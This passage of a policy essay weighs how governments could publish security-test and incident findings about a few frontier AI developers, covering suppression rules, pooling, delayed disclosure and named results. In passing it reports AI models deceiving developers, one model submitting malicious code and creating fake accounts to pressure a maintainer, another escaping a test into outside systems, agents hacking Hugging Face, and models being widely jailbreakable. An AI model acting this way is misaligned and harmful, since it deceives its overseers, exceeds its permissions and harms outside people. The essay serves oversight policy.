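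The first report may thus contain very few incidents, or none. If it contains none, readers will learn that the state reviewed no qualifying incident at any developer. If it contains one, the "aggregated" total will describe a single case. The developer would also be unlikely to stay anonymous in most such cases, because three of the four categories require injury, death or harm on a very large scale, and reporters would probably have covered the event and named the company months earlier.

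The fourth category is different, because a model could deceive its developer without anyone outside the company noticing. Anonymity would therefore have an effect in this category, and the main objection to it is also strongest here. CalMatters noted that the public will not learn which AI models pose the threats described in the report. Someone who uses one of these models at work would learn that an unnamed model had deceived its developer, but not whether to stop using the one they use.

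The office must also leave out anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity, public safety, or national security, and anything that other laws prohibit it from publishing. Because there are so few developers, the office could reasonably worry that almost any technical detail would identify the company and expose a weakness. It could satisfy the law by publishing a count and a few general sentences. That would protect the company well but give other developers little to learn from.

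The law exempts the incident reports from California's Public Records Act, so nobody can use records requests to seek developers' names the way Mabee sought those of power companies. But after weighing the risks, officials can share the reports with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, so legislators could learn names that are withheld from voters. Each new group of readers also increases the chance of a leak, as the ratings of OpenAI and Anthropic illustrate.

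Competitors may be able to work out more than the public can. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) warns that someone could combine carefully crafted incident reports with published totals to infer sensitive details about a competitor's incident. In the simplest case, if California publishes a total of three deception incidents and a developer reported two of them, that developer knows the third came from somewhere else. With four possible rivals, it can start looking for other clues. Since the portal also accepts reports from the public, a competitor could submit its own reports to see how the totals change, though the office might decline to review them.

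Under the law, the state may let developers comply through an equivalent federal rule that does not require them to tell California about incidents, so some cases could be missing from the report's totals. The attorney general must also publish a separate anonymized report each year about reports from whistleblowers at these companies. A vague description might hide the company from the public, but its managers will recognize the events and perhaps the employee who complained.

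California's report will be one of several sources. New York and Illinois have also passed laws on incident reporting by frontier developers, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). If several states eventually publish totals for the same few companies under different definitions, readers will be able to compare them. A case counted in one state's total but not another's would have to meet only the first state's definition, which would give readers another clue to what happened.

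The rules may soon change. In November 2026, the Governor of California announced next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight (*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). A broader definition of an incident would add cases to the report and make its totals more useful. It might also make individual cases somewhat harder to pick out, unless most came from the same company.

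### From color labels to model names

The UK government has already published test results for frontier AI models under anonymous labels. In May 2024, its AI Safety Institute released *Advanced AI evaluations at AISI*, which reported tests of five language models from major companies and identified them only by colors, such as Red and Green. Readers could see that one model did better than another at a task, but they could not use the result to choose a product or to ask a company for an explanation.

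The institute reported that all the models it tested were highly vulnerable to basic jailbreaks, which are simple tricks that get a model to ignore its safety rules. Because this finding applied to every model, labeling the models by color did not protect any of their developers from it.

Since the public can use many of these models, an outsider could also try to identify Red or Green by giving similar tasks to each likely candidate and comparing the results. The match would be imperfect, because companies update their models and the institute did not publish all its questions. Network tests do not have this problem, because nobody outside the government can legally repeat a red team's break-in at each developer to find out which one an advisory describes.

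By 2026 the institute, now called the AI Security Institute, was naming models. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published on December 1, it reported that these two OpenAI models had taken over its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded. If the institute had still used color labels, readers could not have seen that this improvement was between models from the same company.

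The institute has named models in unflattering reports as well. In October 2026, it published an investigation of a July test in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. Because the institute named the model, outsiders could compare its account with Anthropic's own assessment of the same incident.

The change is decent evidence that a government can name frontier models without losing all access to them. But developers might not accept being named in tests of their own networks. When a model breaks into a difficult simulated network, the result is alarming but may also impress some customers. A company gains no such advantage when its own network fails a test, and publishing the result may help someone steal its model weights.

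In a September 2026 security advisory, the US government also named the American models that had been targets of distillation, in which one developer trains a model on the answers of another developer's model. An attacker can do this without entering the company's network, because distillation uses answers the company already gives its users. Readers could learn from the names whose models others wanted to imitate, but not how well any of those companies guarded their weights.

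## Ways to publish findings about a handful of developers

When a finding could be about only four or five developers, leaving out the developer's name protects it very little. A government that still wants to publish has to withhold other details too, delay publication, restrict who can read the findings, or get the developer's permission to name it. Each choice affects what defenders, the public and attackers learn, and whether companies would still agree to be tested.

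Companies' agreement matters because CISA can test a private company only at the company's request. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* that AI developers may also decline the federal government's new tests of whether their models can hack.

### Minimum-number rules

Statistics offices often publish figures about industries with very few firms, so they have to stop firms from learning a rival's figures by subtracting their own from the total. The simplest remedy is to suppress any figure that covers fewer firms than a set threshold. Agencies commonly require at least three firms, and some require five or more.

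A threshold is not enough when one firm is much larger than the rest, so statisticians also use the p% rule. They subtract the two largest contributions from a total and suppress the total if the remainder is less than p% of the largest contribution.

Suppose an agency tests the five invented developers from the earlier example and wants to report how many machines its red team took over. The team took over 500 at Avocet, 300 at Bittern, 40 at Curlew, 20 at Dunlin and 10 at Egret, or 870 in total. Without Avocet and Bittern, 70 remain. If p is 15, the remainder has to be at least 75 (15% of 500), so the agency must suppress the total. If the agency published it, Bittern could subtract its own 300 and conclude that Avocet lost at most 570 machines, which is only 14% above the true number.

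American antitrust agencies once had a similar guideline, meant to stop competitors from using shared data to fix prices or wages. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission wrote it for health care in the 1990s, but companies in other industries relied on it too. The agencies would not normally challenge an exchange of data if it met these conditions:

- A third party managed the exchange.
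- The data were more than three months old.
- Each statistic drew on at least five contributors, none of which accounted for more than 25% of it.
- Recipients could not work out any one contributor's figures.

Both agencies withdrew the guideline in 2023. Doha Mekki, then a senior Justice Department official, argued that machine learning and pricing algorithms had made old data more useful to competitors.

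Five developers would just meet the guideline's minimum, so if one refused, the agency couldn't publish any statistics. It also couldn't publish separate figures for developers that rent their data centers and those that own them, because one group has only two developers and the other has three. The total of 870 machines would fail the 25% limit, because Avocet accounts for 57% of it.

The rules produce odd outcomes for pass-or-fail results. In the table, each failure counts as a contribution of one. The third column applies the p% rule to the number of passes as well as failures, because readers can calculate one number from the other.

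| Failures among five | p% rule, failures only | p% rule, failures and passes | 25% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Suppress | Suppress | Suppress |
| 2 | Suppress | Suppress | Suppress |
| 3 | Publish | Suppress | Suppress |
| 4 | Publish | Suppress | Publish |
| 5 | Publish | Publish | Publish |

All three versions would let the agency publish that all five developers failed, which reveals every developer's result. Statisticians designed the p% rule to hide the size of a firm's contribution, and it works badly when the secret is whether the firm contributed at all. The antitrust guideline's last condition would forbid publishing five failures. But if the agency then published only when every developer had passed, readers would learn to take its silence to mean that at least one had failed.

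The agency could still publish a few averages, such as the time developers took to disconnect an infected machine, as long as no single developer's results dominated them. It would have to stop publishing them when a developer joined or left, because readers could compare the figures from before and after to work out that developer's results. The averages would give defenders a benchmark and the public a rough idea of the industry's security. They would be of almost no use to attackers, so companies would have little reason to refuse a test.

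### A wider pool

An agency could make a handful of AI developers harder to identify by pooling them with cloud providers, chip firms or defense contractors. One possible pool is the AI sector proposed by Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that wants the government to designate AI as critical infrastructure. Johnson (2026) reported in *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* that the proposed sector includes data centers, chips and the platforms that run AI models, as well as the models and their weights.

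Pooling results with those of other companies hides the developers' identities well, but it also hides how the developers did as a group. If an agency tests five developers and 45 other companies and reports 10 failures, the public can't tell whether all five developers failed or none did.

The pool may also be smaller than it looks, since Google could appear in it as a developer, a chip designer and a cloud provider.

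Defense contractors probably face the most similar threat, because foreign intelligence services target them too. Developers could learn from them how to isolate sensitive networks and limit what suppliers can access. Cloud providers' technology is more like the developers' own. But neither group can teach developers much about how to let hundreds of researchers work with a model's weights without letting any of them copy the file, or how to contain an AI agent during a test. If the agency includes a lesson like that, readers will know it came from a developer, and the number of organizations it could have come from will fall from 50 back to five.

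The same problem affects the sector label in a single-case advisory. Matt Hayden, a former homeland security official, told Johnson that the government could cover frontier models through an existing sector, such as information technology. That label would fit thousands of companies, but it would protect the developer only if CISA also left out everything specific to AI. Companies would probably accept either kind of pooling, since neither would burden them much.

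### Delay until repair

Delaying publication until a developer has fixed its weaknesses makes identifying it less dangerous, though no harder. Attackers who work out the name can no longer use the published route. Defenders can get a full account, although it may describe equipment that developers have since replaced.

Researchers who find flaws in software often set a deadline for fixing them. Google's Project Zero, for example, normally gives a manufacturer 90 days before it publishes the details, even if the flaw is still open. The threat of publication puts pressure on the manufacturer. A government could hardly make the same threat about a route to model weights, since publishing it could help a foreign state steal them.

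Without a deadline, findings about slow companies stay unpublished. Suppose three of five developers finish their repairs within a year and two need four years. In the second year, readers will see three solved problems and nothing about the two that remain. The agency could announce how many cases are still open, but that would be another small count among five companies.

Companies have kept some incidents quiet for a long time. OpenAI told its employees in April 2023 that a hacker had gotten into its internal messaging system, but according to Fortune (2024), the public learned of it from The New York Times in July 2024. A publication delay whose length depends on the company could therefore become permanent unless someone leaks the story.

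Quick disclosure also has drawbacks. In September 2026, Google disclosed that its Gemini model had escaped from a test and entered three outside systems. Slashdot's *Gemini Breached Three Outside Systems, and Claude-Using Researchers Breached OpenAI* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, who heads an AI safety organization, questioning why Google hadn't disclosed the incident sooner. But Anthropic, which had disclosed similar incidents, later said that its first analysis was limited because it wanted to disclose them promptly. An agency that waits for a developer to make repairs before publishing can use the time to check its account.

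### Fixes without a case

An agency can also publish its findings as general advice, without saying any company had the problem. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) describes voluntary guidance from October 2026 in which CISA, the NSA and other agencies advised developers on containing models during tests. CISA could add lessons from red team assessments to such guidance.

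An agency that publishes its findings as general recommendations would have to time them carefully. If a new recommendation appeared a month after a test that people in the industry had heard about, they could guess that the test prompted it. Updating the recommendations on a fixed date each year and including lessons from other industries would make the source harder to guess.

Developers would get clear instructions but, as with CISA's pooled figures, no account of how the attacks unfolded. They also couldn't tell which of 50 recommendations came from a successful break-in and which were only precautions. CISA could mark the recommendations that address weaknesses its team had seen in practice, but each mark would reveal that at least one of a handful of developers had that weakness.

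Attackers can infer weaknesses from fixes, though a fix helps them less than a full account of a break-in. The agency should still hold off on publishing a fix that points to an unfamiliar attack method until developers have had time to apply it.

Companies would have little reason to object. The public would learn what good security looks like, but not which companies practice it. A determined reader could compare the advice with the security documents that California requires large developers to publish, but those documents describe developers' plans, and only a test can show whether those plans work.

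### Circulation among developers

CISA could give developers much more detail if it shared the findings only with them. One developer's account of how a red team reached its model weights would be more useful to the other four than anything CISA could safely publish.

Since July 2025, the federal government has been planning a center where AI companies could share security information. Cybersecurity Dive reported in February 2026 that a draft plan for this AI information sharing and analysis center, or AI-ISAC, was still passing through the agencies and had no timeline. Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026) described talks across government and industry. The center does not appear to have opened since.

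Several other channels exist or are in preparation, but none seems designed to circulate findings about developers' own networks:

- CISA (2025) published a playbook for voluntarily sharing information about threats to AI systems.
- The White House announced a group in July 2026 in which developers and essential services would share software flaws that AI had found, according to Insurance Journal's *US to Launch AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026).
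- The Open Secure AI Alliance, a group led by the chipmaker Nvidia, plans an exchange for findings about AI security, as Muncaster (2026), in *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*, reported. But the alliance started without OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, according to Cawley (2026), in *Nvidia launches Open Secure AI Alliance*.

CISA's role is uncertain. Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force*, found that the agency was missing from public discussions of a new federal task force on AI and cybersecurity. If another agency takes charge of AI security, it may not have its own red team or CISA's experience writing up tests.

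Other developers would also often recognize the company in a report, and they compete with it for customers and staff. A developer might accept being recognized if all five took a test and each had to share its findings, but it would have less reason to go first.

Antitrust law may discourage some of this sharing. Schnabel and Crane (2026), in *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, support a bill to keep the law from deterring legitimate work on AI security risks. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, thinks developers already have more room to cooperate than the debate suggests. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked its contributors about a much harder case in that debate, which is how the law should treat competitors that agree to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities. Telling a competitor about a repaired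 flaw is very different from such an agreement, provided the report leaves out details such as the dates of training runs.

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from antitrust claims when they exchange certain information about cyber threats. It was close to expiring in mid-November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026). CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, could avoid part of the antitrust risk by writing the report itself, so that developers receive it from the government rather than from one another.

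Leaks are harder to avoid. If 20 people at each of five developers read a report, and each independently has a 1% chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak is about 63% (1 − 0.99^100). CISA could reduce the risk by marking the report TLP:RED, its strictest sharing label, which limits a document to the individuals who receive it. With three readers at each developer, the chance would fall to about 14%, but 15 people may be too few to make the repairs.

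The public would learn nothing directly. Legislators could ask for a confidential briefing, but voters could not check what they did with the information.

### Named results, with consent

The public learns the most when an agency names the developer, which the agency can do without describing the break-in. With the developer's consent, it could publish the developer's name, the standard used in the test, the test's date and length, and whether the developer met the standard. The staffs of FERC and NERC proposed a similar format for power companies in 2019.

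The wording would need care, because a test like CISA's can show that a developer falls short of SL3 but not that it meets SL5.

If developers can decide whether to consent to publication after seeing their results, they will publish good results and withhold bad ones, and outsiders won't know whether a company with no published results failed or was never tested. An agency could require consent before the test, but fewer developers might volunteer. As a compromise, it could give a developer that fails a fixed period to make repairs and take a second test, then publish both results. However, the agency shouldn't announce the test in advance, so that the developer's security staff don't expect it.

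It is also unclear who would write the standard. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reported that the body is modeled on FINRA, the American brokerage industry's self-regulator. The companies hope to launch it by early 2027 without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026). FINRA, by contrast, answers to a federal regulator and publishes its disciplinary actions with the names of those disciplined. Developers that write their own standard could choose one they already meet, so a government test against it would reassure the public only if outsiders thought the standard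 was demanding enough.

### The break-in at OpenAI

In one private case of named disclosure, three researchers from Hacktron began breaking into OpenAI on July 23, 2026, and had access to employees' accounts by July 25. The public heard about it almost two months later. To prove that they could reach the company's private code, the researchers submitted a harmless proposed change, then stopped without examining the code, according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic's Claude helped cybersecurity researchers breach OpenAI* (2026).

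The researchers reported the problem through OpenAI's bug bounty program, which pays outsiders for finding flaws. OpenAI responded promptly and paid them $6,500, according to CBS News' *AI security experts say they used Claude to hack ChatGPT* (2026). On September 13, they published a detailed technical account that named the company, gave the date of the break-in and described what they could reach. They also warned other organizations using the same forum software to update it.

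From the disclosure, defenders at unrelated organizations learned of a flaw they could fix, and the public learned that three outsiders had reached a leading AI developer's private code within days. The route into OpenAI no longer worked by the time it was published, but attackers could still try the forum flaw on organizations that hadn't updated.

OpenAI kept its program open after the publicity. In November, it raised its top reward to $172,000 (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*) and planned a security sprint with outside researchers (Ticong, 2026, *OpenAI Expands AI Security Testing and Raises Bug Bounties*). There is no evidence that the September case prompted either change. OpenAI's response is an encouraging sign that a developer can tolerate being named, but only a modest one, because outsiders will look for flaws in OpenAI's systems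 whether or not it pays them, while a developer can avoid a government red team by not asking for one.

Governments could usefully copy a detail from another named publication. In August 2026, two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, investigated how OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face, spending six days on OpenAI's premises. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) gave the dates they had covered and stated that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. CISA's phrase "in coordination with the assessed organization" gives readers much less information about what the organization removed.

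### Comparing the options

The entries in the table are for an agency that applies each option carefully, for example by publishing a result with the developer's name only after the developer has had time to make repairs.

| Option | What defenders learn | What the public learns | What attackers learn | Would companies agree to a test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum-number rules | A few averages | A rough idea of the industry | Almost nothing | Probably |
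| Wider pool | General lessons, few about AI | Little about developers | Little | Probably |
| Delay until repair | Full details, possibly out of date | What went wrong, often with a guessable name | Methods that no longer work on that developer | Perhaps, if they trust the agency to wait |
| Fixes without a case | What to do, but not why others failed to do it | What good security looks like | Hints about common weaknesses | Very likely |
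| Circulation among developers | The most detail, and the soonest | Nothing directly | Nothing, unless someone leaks it | Perhaps, if rivals share too |
| Named result against a standard | Very little | How one developer did | Roughly how strong a developer's defenses are | Least likely, at least for those that expect to fail |

For defenders, the best option is to share the findings among the developers and give general fixes to smaller AI companies outside that group. Only named results let customers and legislators tell well-defended developers from badly defended ones, so publishing names serves the public best.

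After the same test, an agency could publish which companies met the standard and send developers a confidential report that doesn't name the company it describes. But if only one company has publicly fallen short, its rivals will know whose network the report describes. The agency could give the rivals the fixes immediately and hold back the full account until that company has made its repairs.
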